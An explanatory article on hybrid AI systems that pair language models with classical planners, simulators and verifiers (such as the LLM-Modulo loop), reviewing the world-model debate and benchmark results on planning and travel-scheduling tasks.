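# Hybrid systems that pair language models with external planners, simulators and verifiers

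## What is the missing-world-model argument, and what would a hybrid system change?

A hybrid system pairs a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, with at least one outside program that plans, simulates or checks. For example, a dispatcher at a haulage firm might ask a language model for a delivery route, then check it with software that stores the roads, opening hours and bridge weight limits. The model makes suggestions from broad but imprecise knowledge, while the software does the arithmetic and applies the same rules on every run. Researchers have built such systems for mathematics, programming, planning puzzles and robots, often under the name neuro-symbolic AI.

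Hybrid systems bear on a dispute about how capable, and how dangerous, language models can become. Several prominent researchers hold that language models lack a *world model*. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, described a world model in an April 2026 lecture as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

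Other writers use the term differently. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses it to mean a stable, updatable internal record of some set of things, such as a chess program's record of which piece stands on which square. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" because researchers also apply it to video generators and learned simulators. For agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, prediction is the part that matters. So a world model is whatever lets a system predict the state that follows from an action, whether it is inside a neural network or in an outside program. For the haulage firm, it is whatever predicts where the truck will be at three o'clock if it leaves at noon by the coast road.

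### The argument in three premises

Critics of language models seldom lay the argument out step by step. Put in order, it runs:

1. Dangerous pursuit of goals over many steps requires predicting the effects of actions.
2. Language models trained mainly on text do not predict those effects dependably.
3. So agents built on language models will fail at long, consequential tasks.

Premise 3 is strictly a conclusion, but it also serves as a premise for a further claim about risk. In a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, covered by The Decoder, LeCun argued that language models cannot truly plan and therefore pose no existential threat at present. But a system that fails at a task can still do damage. LeCun told his audience at Brown University that acting without foreseeing the consequences "might be dangerous". For example, a truck that crosses a bridge too weak to carry it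 breaks the bridge as well as failing to deliver its parcels. At most, then, the argument rules out an agent that works steadily towards a harmful end and gets round obstacles, but it doesn't rule out accidents.

Premise 1 has a theorem behind it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a finite environment whose state the agent sees in full and in which it can get from any state to any other. Goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, or either-or choices between such sequences. An agent counts as competent if, on every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate of *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and that the error of this estimate is at most

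$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses goals that an agent can meet in either of two mutually exclusive ways. The agent's choice of action shows which way is more likely to succeed for it, and enough of these choices give an estimate of the probability that an action works. For an action that works half the time and an agent that does at least 90% as well as the best possible one, the bound on the estimate's error depends on how many sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence. With two sub-goals the bound is about 0.75, which rules out nothing, and with 51 it is about 0.1. An agent that handles long sequences of goals must therefore have accurate predictions encoded in its behaviour, even if nobody built a world model into it. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The error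 fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, although every agent failed some goals completely and so violated the theorem's assumption.

Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent concerned only with its next step needs no world model, which is why premise 1 has to refer to many steps. The theorem shows that the predictions can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, but not whether the agent uses them to plan. It assumes the agent can observe its whole environment, though a successor, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim beyond that case. It also covers only agents that are competent across a range of goals, so it doesn't apply to an agent that reaches one harmful goal by following a memorized recipe. Premise 1 is therefore better supported for flexible agents than for narrow ones.

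The support for premise 2 is empirical, and evidence about language models goes out of date quickly. Marcus, writing in June 2025, cites chess. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, then one of OpenAI's reasoning models, to make illegal moves after as few as four moves. On planning puzzles, *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. Both o3 and GPT-4 have long since had successors.

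LeCun adds a reason to expect such failures to last. He told Gamble, whose firm invests in AMI Labs, in *AI for the Real World* that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Raw bytes are a crude measure, since one moment of vision mostly repeats the last. He also argues that predicting the next word works because a dictionary is finite, whereas a video has infinitely many possible continuations. That second point is about the physical world, and LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols comes close to being the reasoning itself.

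Zhu suggests, however, that a model trained to continue text may learn the dynamics of the world, because text often describes what people do and what happens next. *WMLLM* (2026) cites studies in which language models approximate how an environment changes, especially when the environment consists of text. Premise 2 is compatible with much of this evidence, because it denies only that language models predict dependably, not that they sometimes predict correctly. Whether their predictions are dependable is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between chess, code and kitchen tasks.

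### Where the hybrid reply attaches

Premise 1 requires that something predict the effects of actions, but it need not be the language model. The theorem of Richens and colleagues holds whatever the agent's architecture, so if the agent is a language model plus a route planner, the predictions one recovers from its behaviour may come from the planner. A reader can accept premises 1 and 2 and still reject premise 3, which follows only if the prediction has to happen inside the language model. Marcus partly resists this argument, granting that outside tools such as web search help but calling them only a partial workaround.

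The *proposer* is the language model when it suggests candidates, such as the route "depot, bakery, school, depot" for the haulage firm. A *verifier* is any outside program or procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate, such as a checker that adds up the driving hours and rejects a route that exceeds the legal limit. A *simulator* computes what would happen if someone carried out the candidate. For example, it might show that the truck would arrive at the school after the gates had closed. A verifier may contain a simulator or only a list of rules.

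A *classical planner* is a search program that needs no proposer. It starts from a formal description of a problem. For a delivery problem, the description lists the trucks, parcels, roads and permitted actions (load, drive, unload), with the conditions and effects of each action. The planner then finds a sequence of actions that delivers every parcel. The standard notation for these descriptions is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025) write in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* that the field has spent more than sixty years developing software that can solve unfamiliar planning problems.

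Such programs can offer two guarantees, soundness and completeness. *Soundness* means that the system accepts nothing that is wrong according to the verifier's own model of the world. A route checker that never approves a crossing its map shows as overweight is sound, even if the council closed the bridge yesterday and nobody updated the map. *Completeness* means that the system finds a solution whenever one exists, so a complete route planner reports failure only when no legal route exists. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that when a language model proposes candidates and a verifier checks them, soundness comes from the verifier, while completeness depends on whether the language model ever proposes a candidate that works.

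### Four ways to divide the work

Builders of hybrid systems have split the labour in four main ways.

1. The model translates a problem for a solver. A customer's email goes in, a PDDL file comes out, and a classical planner finds the route.

2. The model proposes and a verifier checks. The model drafts routes until one passes or the budget runs out, a loop called generate-and-test. In LLM-Modulo, the framework that Kambhampati and colleagues propose, the verifier's objections also go into the next prompt.

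3. The model writes the simulator or the rules. In WorldCoder, one of the systems that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers, a language model writes Python code for how the world changes, and the Python interpreter then does the predicting. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, favour a similar arrangement for planning, in which the model writes a solver for a whole family of problems and developers can verify it before use.

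4. The model calls tools as it sees fit. The harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and retries, puts a map or a planner within reach, and the model decides whether and when to use it. The programme of ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) includes one such design, which connects a planning framework to language models through MCP, a protocol for offering them tools.

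These arrangements differ mainly in where errors can slip through. If a translation drops the weight limit, the planner will produce a correct route for the wrong problem. When the model writes the simulator, a bug affects every later prediction, but people can find it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) gives as code's main advantage that people can inspect, replay and verify it separately from the model. Letting the model choose when to call tools offers the least protection, since it may never consult the planner. Kambhampati and colleagues warn against confusing acting with planning, because being able to call a service does not guarantee that a series of calls will reach the goal. Making a system hybrid guarantees little by itself, and Katz and colleagues describe earlier pairings of language models with limited outside search as inherently unsound and incomplete.

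### When the missing world model is a component gap

LeCun, Marcus and Kambhampati all doubt that language models can plan by themselves, but they propose different remedies. LeCun wants a new architecture that learns abstract states of the world from video and other sensory data and makes its predictions in terms of those states. According to Marketplace's *large language models versus world models* (2025), Marcus wants humans to program some of the world's rules into the system. Kambhampati would keep the language model as a source of ideas and use external verifiers to check the results.

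Kambhampati's proposal treats the missing world model as a *component gap*, meaning a lack that engineers can fill by attaching a separate part, without redesigning the language model. A navigation device fills such a gap for a driver with no sense of direction, but nothing on the dashboard can answer quickly enough to help a driver who cannot judge distances. The language model's lack may resemble the first driver's in some fields and the second's in others. Three tests help decide which, and a field has to pass all of them to count as having a component gap, because failing any one leaves premise 3 unrefuted in that field.

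1. Does the outside part exist for the field, or can someone build it? Software comes off best. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that programs behave almost like deterministic state machines and that their failures leave traces in logs, so a running program can serve as its own world model. Elsewhere the part may be missing. LeCun's example of planning a patient's treatment to control blood sugar depends on a good predictive model of that patient, which somebody would first have to make. Kambhampati and colleagues concede the general point about simulators in an aside: "someone has to write that simulator too".

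2. Is the part reliable there? Reliability includes what reaches the verifier as well as what the verifier does with it. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that got all 42 of its unit cases right and still let errors through, because the language model under test had handed it the wrong sub-problems. The final answer never reached it.

3. Can the language model make good use of the part? Kambhampati and colleagues tested this on Blocksworld, a toy domain in which the planner must stack blocks in a given order. With a sound plan checker sending back objections for up to 15 rounds, the language model solved 82% of the problems. They then gave the blocks and actions misleading names and left the logic unchanged, and the figure dropped to about 10%. The checker was exactly as reliable as before, and any plan it passed was still correct by its model, but the language model could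 hardly produce a plausible plan for it to check.

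## How does a language model work with an external verifier?

LLM-Modulo, the framework in which Kambhampati and colleagues ran that stacking test, takes its name loosely from SAT Modulo Theories, a technique in which a general logic solver proposes answers and specialist procedures check them. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, built the loop for scheduling problems and published some of the messages that passed through it. In one of their problems, Michelle, Steven and Jerry need to meet for an hour on a Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. The loop handles it like this:

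1. A prompt generator combines the request with instructions, the three calendars and a handful of solved examples.
2. The language model proposes a candidate, in this case 12:00 to 13:00.
3. A format critic checks that a program can read the answer. If it can't, the loop skips to step 5 with the format error alone.
4. The other critics test the candidate against the constraints. The calendar task needs only one critic, which looks for clashes, and it returned "Jerry is busy on Monday between 11:30 and 12:30".
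5. A controller merges the critics' messages into one new prompt, which also contains the original request and the rejected answer.
6. The model proposes again, and the new candidate goes back to step 3.
7. The loop ends when every critic approves a candidate, or when the budget runs out. Gundawar and colleagues allowed ten rounds.

Only one slot that Monday, 14:30 to 15:30, suits all three people. If the model never proposes it, the loop ends without an approved answer.

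### Critics, controller and the model's other jobs

Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish hard critics from soft ones. Hard critics test whether a plan is correct, such as whether each step makes the next one possible, the timing works and the plan stays within budget. They can be rule checkers, sets of unit tests or simulators. Soft critics rate qualities such as style or fit with the user's preferences. A plan counts as valid once it passes all the hard critics.

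A language model may serve as a soft critic but not as a hard one. Kambhampati and colleagues base this rule on experiments in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When it criticized its own answers over several rounds, it did worse than with no criticism, because it failed to recognize correct colourings it had already produced and went on to a wrong one. These experiments are weak evidence about newer models.

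A critic can return only a rejection, name one error, or list every error. A *constructive* critic suggests a repair. For the Monday meeting, it might return the hours when Jerry is free. The controller then decides what to pass on. It can forward the messages in turn, have a language model summarize them, or word the prompt so that the next candidate comes from a different part of the space of possible plans.

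Besides proposing plans, the language model rewrites each one in the notation that a particular critic needs, such as a timeline for the critic that checks times. It helps users fill in details missing from their requests, and it helps experts write the domain models that the critics rely on, though writing these models has its own difficulties. It can also draft the code for some critics. In an early travel-planning test, it drew up the list of critics too, with light human supervision.

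People take part once per field, when they approve the domain model, and once per problem, when they clarify the request. Kambhampati and colleagues keep them out of the loop because checking every candidate would take too much of their time, and because a person who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be supplying the solution. This second risk is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner.

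### A block puzzle worked by hand

Suppose block C sits on block A, and A and B are on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can hold one block at a time and has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack a block on another, or unstack a block from another. Each action has preconditions, which are conditions that must be true before it can start. To pick up a block, for example, the hand must be empty and nothing can be on top of the block.

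For puzzles like this, Kambhampati and colleagues use a program called VAL as the hard critic. It steps through a plan, checking the preconditions of each action and, at the end, whether the goal holds. The messages below are simplified versions of what such a checker could return.

The model might go straight for the top of the tower: pick up A, then stack it on B. The critic rejects this immediately.

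> Step 1, pick up A: precondition fails. C is on A.

The model now moves C out of the way first. Its new plan is to unstack C from A, put C on the table, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B and stack B on C.

> Step 5, pick up B: precondition fails. A is on B.

If the model had stopped after stacking A on B, every action would have been legal, but the critic would still have rejected the plan because B was not on C. Starting by placing B on C doesn't help either, because C is still on A, which leaves A under two blocks. Planning researchers call this puzzle the Sussman anomaly. A planner cannot solve it by finishing one half of the goal and then turning to the other.

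A valid plan clears A, builds the lower part of the tower, and only then moves A.

| Step | Action | Why it is legal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Hand empty, nothing on C | Hand holds C |
| 2 | Put C on the table | Hand holds C | All three blocks on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | Hand empty, nothing on B | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, nothing on C | B on C, A on the table |
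| 5 | Pick up A | Hand empty, nothing on A | Hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A, nothing on B | A on B on C |

The two error messages each identify one illegal step but don't include this plan, so the model has to work out a better order itself, and it might fail. If each new prompt shows only the latest rejected plan, the model could alternate between the same two bad plans until the budget runs out.

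### What the loop guarantees

A weak language model doesn't make the loop less sound, because every plan the loop returns has passed the hard critics. But the loop can still return a plan that breaks a rule no critic checks. In one example from Gundawar and colleagues, the small model GPT-4o-mini planned a trip to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, and booked a "Cozy Brooklyn Room" next to the Pratt Institute, which is in New York. The critics returned an error about the room's minimum number of nights but none about its location, presumably because the benchmark's artificial data list the room under Myrtle Beach.

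In another task in the study, the model must schedule meetings with as many friends as possible in one day. As Gundawar and colleagues describe it, the critic for this task checks only whether each meeting is feasible, so a schedule that met one friend out of ten would pass. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the number of friends met, which the task is meant to maximize.

Completeness depends on the proposer. Let *p<sub>j</sub>* be the chance that the candidate in round *j* is valid, given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance of success within *k* rounds is then

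$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-p_j)$$

If a model has a 5% chance of producing a valid plan in every round, it will succeed within ten rounds about 40% of the time and within a hundred rounds about 99% of the time. If the model would never produce a valid plan for some problem, more rounds don't help. Good error messages can raise the chance from one round to the next, but the critics don't write plans unless someone builds them to.

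A critic that is too strict also reduces completeness. The answer key for the calendar problems listed one correct meeting time for each, although some had several. A loop that used this key as its critic would have rejected valid answers, so Gundawar and colleagues rewrote the scoring to accept any valid time.

### Why check candidates instead of calling a solver?

Kambhampati and colleagues prefer this loop to having the model translate the problem for a solver, because a solver accepts only problems that its notation can express and may become very slow on large ones. Critics are also easier to combine. If the haulage firm from the previous section decides that frozen goods must arrive first, it can add a check and leave the others alone, whereas a solver would need a notation that can express the new rule together with all the old ones. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this with mission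 planning at NASA, where various people and programs each review a plan from their own angle and can at most certify that they have no objection.

They concede that a solver can be orders of magnitude cheaper when it can handle the problem. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 of the paper's stacking puzzles in about 0.12 seconds each. So the block puzzle above illustrates the loop well but is a poor reason to build one. Valmeekam and colleagues also put OpenAI's reasoning model o1 into the LLM-Modulo loop, as a better but still fallible proposer.

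A mistake in the translation also carries through to the solver's answer, as with the haulage firm's missing weight limit. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in which a player must push one box to the far end of a corridor. They call their set-up LLM-Modulo, but in it the model writes a PDDL problem and a planner solves it. This did only modestly better than the model alone. Monti and colleagues suspect that models working alone tend to miscount the corridor's length. Their pipeline checks that the PDDL problem is well-formed, but a corridor with one square too few would pass, and the planner would solve it without raising an error.

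Checking candidates still requires some formalization. A calendar critic needs the calendars in a form that a program can read, and a budget critic needs the budget. Benchmarks supply this information, but in other settings someone has to extract it from an email or a conversation, and a mistake there would cause errors in a critic as easily as in a solver. The case for critics is strongest when the rules are easy to state one at a time but the whole problem is hard to state in one notation.

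### The 2024 scheduling study

Gundawar and colleagues tested the loop on four tasks from two benchmarks. In Travel Planner, the model must produce a complete itinerary with flights, meals, attractions and lodging, within a budget and other constraints. The other three tasks, from Google's Natural Plan, are routing a trip through several cities by direct flight, meeting friends around San Francisco, and finding a free slot in people's calendars. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt and with up to ten rounds of the loop.

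| Task (number of problems) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner (180) | 2.78 → 15.00 | 8.33 → 23.89 | 4.44 → 25.00 |
| Trip planning (1,600) | 6.18 → 12.06 | 3.43 → 40.00 | 39.43 → 47.00 |
| Meeting planning (1,000) | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Calendar scheduling (1,000) | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

Every model improved on every task, but even with the loop, GPT-4o produced no approved itinerary for 137 of the 180 Travel Planner requests. A traveller may well prefer no itinerary to a wrong one, but a system that fails to return one for about three-quarters of requests is not very useful for planning trips.

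Part of any such gain comes from having more attempts, and the formula above gives a rough idea of how much. Ten independent attempts, each with GPT-4o's 3.43% chance on trip planning, would solve at most about 30% of the problems, and fewer if some problems were harder than others. GPT-4o solved 40% with the loop, so the critics' messages seem to have helped as well. Many of the original errors may have been small, since GPT-4o alone scored below GPT-4o-mini. On Travel Planner, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 58%, far above the 24% that GPT-4o reached. Most of those problems must have been too hard for it even with repeated attempts and error messages.

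The same limit appears on the hardest problems in each task, where the critics applied the same rules as on the easy ones but the models proposed fewer plans that satisfied them. Of the 200 trips through ten cities, GPT-4o solved none alone and 6 with the loop, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 8 to 15, and GPT-4o-mini solved none either way. On the 60 Travel Planner requests with the most constraints, Claude went from 0 to 12 and GPT-4o from 1 to 8. The gains were larger for meetings with ten people, where Claude went from 11 to 32 out of 100. On the hardest 100 calendar problems, GPT-4o went from 50 to 75.

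The critics in all four tasks were the benchmarks' own evaluation code, so the model got feedback from the same code that graded its final answer. This is a fair test of whether a model can use reliable feedback, but it leaves out the work of building the verifier, which a firm with its own scheduling problem would have to do first. Gundawar and colleagues partly addressed this by asking GPT-4-Turbo to write the critics. After minor fixes to syntax and function calls, its critics matched the originals. But the prompts specified what each critic should check and what data it could use.

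### Which kinds of feedback helped

Gundawar and colleagues then varied the loop, mostly with GPT-4o-mini on the calendar task because that was cheap. The model did consistently worse when they replaced the detailed messages with just a statement that the time didn't work. Passing on only the first error worked about as well as passing on all of them, perhaps because one clash is enough to rule out a calendar slot.

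Accuracy also rose as the prompt included more of the model's previous wrong answers, up to about ten, with little gain beyond that. Adding the critics' messages about those answers made no significant difference. Removing duplicates from the list lowered accuracy, and Gundawar and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps seeing the same wrong answer several times discourages the model from repeating it.

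Results improved most when the loop branched, with the model asked for several candidates at once and each one followed up. GPT-4o-mini then solved 87.4% of the calendar problems, compared with 61.6% in the basic loop. This also beat the basic loop with the much larger GPT-4o, though branching takes more calls to the model. Asking GPT-4o-mini to think step by step raised its score to 68.5%.

On Travel Planner, Gundawar and colleagues tried removing options from the prompt once a critic had ruled them out, such as a flat with a seven-night minimum for a five-night stay. This raised GPT-4o's score from 21.11% with the basic loop to 36.11%, but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's. The basic loop had scored 23.89% with GPT-4o in the main experiment, so differences of two or three points between set-ups may be noise.

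The wording of a message also matters. In one trip-planning example, the request was for 25 days and the model's plan ran to day 32. The critic's message gave a total duration of 41 days and an expected duration of 34. These figures make sense if the critic counts each of the nine travel days twice, once for the departure city and once for the arrival city. The plan was seven days too long, as the difference between the figures shows, but a model that takes the message literally might try to write a 34-day trip.

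### Later tests on the same benchmarks

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) is the closest later test. It also uses a program to score complete plans and return error messages, but it replaces the single chain of revisions with an evolutionary search. The model writes a population of plans, the program scores them, and the model combines and revises the better ones. Four populations develop separately for up to ten generations and occasionally exchange their best plans, producing at most 800 candidates per problem.

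With this method, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, solved 95.6% of the Travel Planner problems, up from 5.6% on a single attempt. It solved only 55.6% when it wrote up to 800 independent candidates and the program only checked for a correct one. If all the problems had been equally hard, 800 attempts at 5.6% each would have solved practically every one. So for nearly half of them, the model's chance of success on a single independent attempt must have been close to zero, and feedback made most of those solvable. When Lee and colleagues passed the remaining failures to the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two models together solved every problem.

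*TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% on Travel Planner with GPT-4o, using the same number of validation requests as the 2024 study and at most eight rounds of refinement. It splits the work into stages for retrieving options, planning and correcting. GPT-4o's 23.89% in the basic loop was therefore due more to that harness than to the model. Refinement can improve one measure while worsening another. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) reports that a loop for repairing budgets raised the share of fully correct itineraries from 25% to 35%, while the share of individual commonsense constraints that the plans met fell from about 89% to 81%. A cheaper hotel may fix the budget but violate another constraint, so every critic has to check each new candidate from scratch.

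On the Natural Plan benchmark, newer models need less help. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, solved 93.0% of the calendar problems, 84.4% of the meeting problems and 98.4% of the trips. Translating the problems into PDDL for a planner did not improve these scores. They call the benchmark saturated, though GPT-5.4 scored only 5.3% on the trips. They attribute the low trip scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini partly to the answer key, which counts a travel day as a day in both cities, while these models count it only for the city of departure. GPT-5.4 may well have lost marks for the same reason. A critic built from that key would reject sensible plans, and the model could pass only by counting days the same way.

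La Malfa and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to compare each plan with the answer key. When they regraded identical plans, the score for one task varied by as much as 12 percentage points. A judge this inconsistent could not serve as a hard critic, and small differences between these scores mean little.

Harder travel benchmarks leave more room for improvement, but a verifier may not easily provide that improvement. *TREK* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 533 solvable travel requests. Of the model's plans, 94.9% contained no invented facts and 86.3% were physically possible, but only 46.2% met all the benchmark's requirements. The model's main weakness was in meeting all of the traveller's explicit and implicit needs, which it did on only 50.7% of the requests. A program can easily check whether a flight exists or a train leaves on time, but it is much harder to write one that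 checks whether a plan meets needs the traveller never mentioned.

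## Can language models now plan without outside help?

Kambhampati and colleagues designed LLM-Modulo on the premise that language models cannot plan by themselves, and in 2024 the evidence for that premise was strong. Their figure of about 12% for GPT-4 was an average across domains, and GPT-4 did better on Blocksworld alone. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested ten models on 600 Blocksworld stacking puzzles with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third, and the best model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%.

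They also posed the puzzles as *obfuscated problems*, with the names changed as in the LLM-Modulo test or replaced by random strings. Every model solved fewer than 5%, and most solved none unless the prompt included a worked example. Even when the prompt explained which ordinary word each strange name stood for, GPT-4 solved only 10%. A program that applied the rules would score the same under any names, so these models' successes seem to have depended heavily on familiar wording.

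### What changed with o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it on the 600 puzzles from the study that timed Fast Downward at 0.12 seconds per problem. It solved 97.8%, taking about 40 seconds on each. The score fell to 52.8% when the puzzles used misleading names and 37.3% when they used random strings. Fast Downward solved every puzzle in all three versions. In Logistics, a delivery domain, o1-preview solved 94% of problems with ordinary names and 52% with random ones.

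Longer problems were much harder for o1-preview. On 110 puzzles with 6 to 20 blocks, each requiring at least 20 moves, it solved 23.6%, and most of those needed fewer than 28 moves. It also had trouble recognizing unsolvable problems. Valmeekam and colleagues altered the goals of 100 small puzzles so that no plan could reach them. o1-preview identified 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote out a full plan anyway for the other 54. With random names, it recognized only 16% of the impossible puzzles and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

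Valmeekam and colleagues then put o1-preview in a loop with a sound verifier, on five sets of harder problems.

| Problems (number) | o1-preview alone | With verifier | Rounds | Cost, alone → with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more moves (110) | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 | $52 → $139 |
| Sokoban, pushing boxes on a grid (55) | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | $43 → $203 |
| Colouring a 20-point network (50) | 64% | 94% | 10 | $27 → $56 |
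| Travel planning (180) | 10% | 65% | 10 | $68 → $432 |
| Trips through ten cities (200) | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | $131 → $535 |

Seven independent attempts, each with a 23.6% chance of success, would solve at most about 85% of the long stacking puzzles. The loop solved more, so the verifier's messages must have helped. On Sokoban the same calculation gives a limit of about 61%, and the loop solved far fewer, which suggests that the model could not solve some of the puzzles however often it tried. The trip-planning run ended after four rounds because of rising costs.

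The smaller o1-mini gained far less from the same verifier on two of these sets, improving from 0.9% to 10% on the long stacking puzzles and from 10.9% to 12.7% on Sokoban. But on easier problems, a weak model with a verifier could beat a stronger model without one. GPT-4o-mini in a 50-round loop solved 97% of the calendar problems for $2.48, while o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70.

Progress over the next few months was modest. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from five PDDL domains. The full version of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode each solved 63.4%, the best result among the models, while Fast Downward solved all but two problems. The models did well at stacking blocks and running an elevator, and badly at mixing drinks and tidying a house, where the planner must keep track of what each hand is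 holding and which objects are in the way.

### Frontier models against competition planners

The strongest evidence that language models can now plan alone comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), whose current version includes models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. The tasks are far larger than the old 600 puzzles. Some have up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

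Each language model received the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. VAL, the plan checker used in the LLM-Modulo work, then checked its plan. The models were compared with three classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain were solved by Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of these planners, and by two of the language models.

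| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
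| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total (360)** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

Obfuscation makes no difference to Scorpion Maidu, so the table has only one column for it. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with the original names but none with obfuscated ones. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement probably came from its training on problems that require reasoning.

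Gemini's lead over the planners is narrow and depends on Childsnack and Spanner, two domains with repetitive action patterns. On the other six, Gemini solved 156 tasks and Scorpion Maidu 181. Using the best of the three planners in each domain would have solved 253. Some of these differences are probably chance, since each model had only one attempt per task and Gemini did better on Transport with meaningless names than with ordinary ones. Even a tie with competition-winning planners would be a large improvement on GPT-3.5's score of zero.

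The frontier models also produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729. Each step has to be legal in the state left by the earlier steps. If a model got each step right 99% of the time, independently, a 200-step plan would be valid only about 13% of the time. At 99.9%, that rises to about 82%. Errors are unlikely to be independent, and the models can correct some of them while reasoning, but a system that often lost track of the state could hardly write such long plans.

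This doesn't necessarily mean that the models search ahead as a planner does. In Blocksworld, the reasoning that Google's interface shows for Gemini often followed a standard recipe of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. The recipe produces long plans but requires little foresight. Mistakes are harder to undo in Sokoban because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Scorpion Maidu solved 22 of the Sokoban tasks and Gemini solved 15.

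Gemini also often identified the domain after Corrêa and colleagues had replaced every name with a random string. It recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, so memories of similar puzzles may have helped it there. If those memories explained its score, obfuscation should have hurt most in the four domains it never recognized. But Gemini lost seven of 104 tasks in the recognized domains and seven of 141 in the others. Recognition therefore can't account for much of the result, though training on planning problems in general still might.

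The comparison also depends on the resources each side could use. The planners were limited to 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory. They would have solved some more tasks with higher limits, although search programs often need far more time for slightly larger problems. The language models used much more computing power. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, while the planners ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, however long. They say classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan.

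### Two kinds of planning ability

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller models, with less favourable results. It used 1,040 questions of eight types about formally specified planning problems. Some questions concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what state an action would produce. Others concern all possible sequences of actions, such as whether any of them leads to a given state, or which conditions every successful plan must meet along the way. In the three-block puzzle from the previous section, one such condition is that nothing is on top of A, since A has to move and C starts on it.

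Huang and colleagues tested openly available models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. The models had between 0.8 billion and 27 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They answered immediately, reasoned first, or used a set of files to record the states they had explored.

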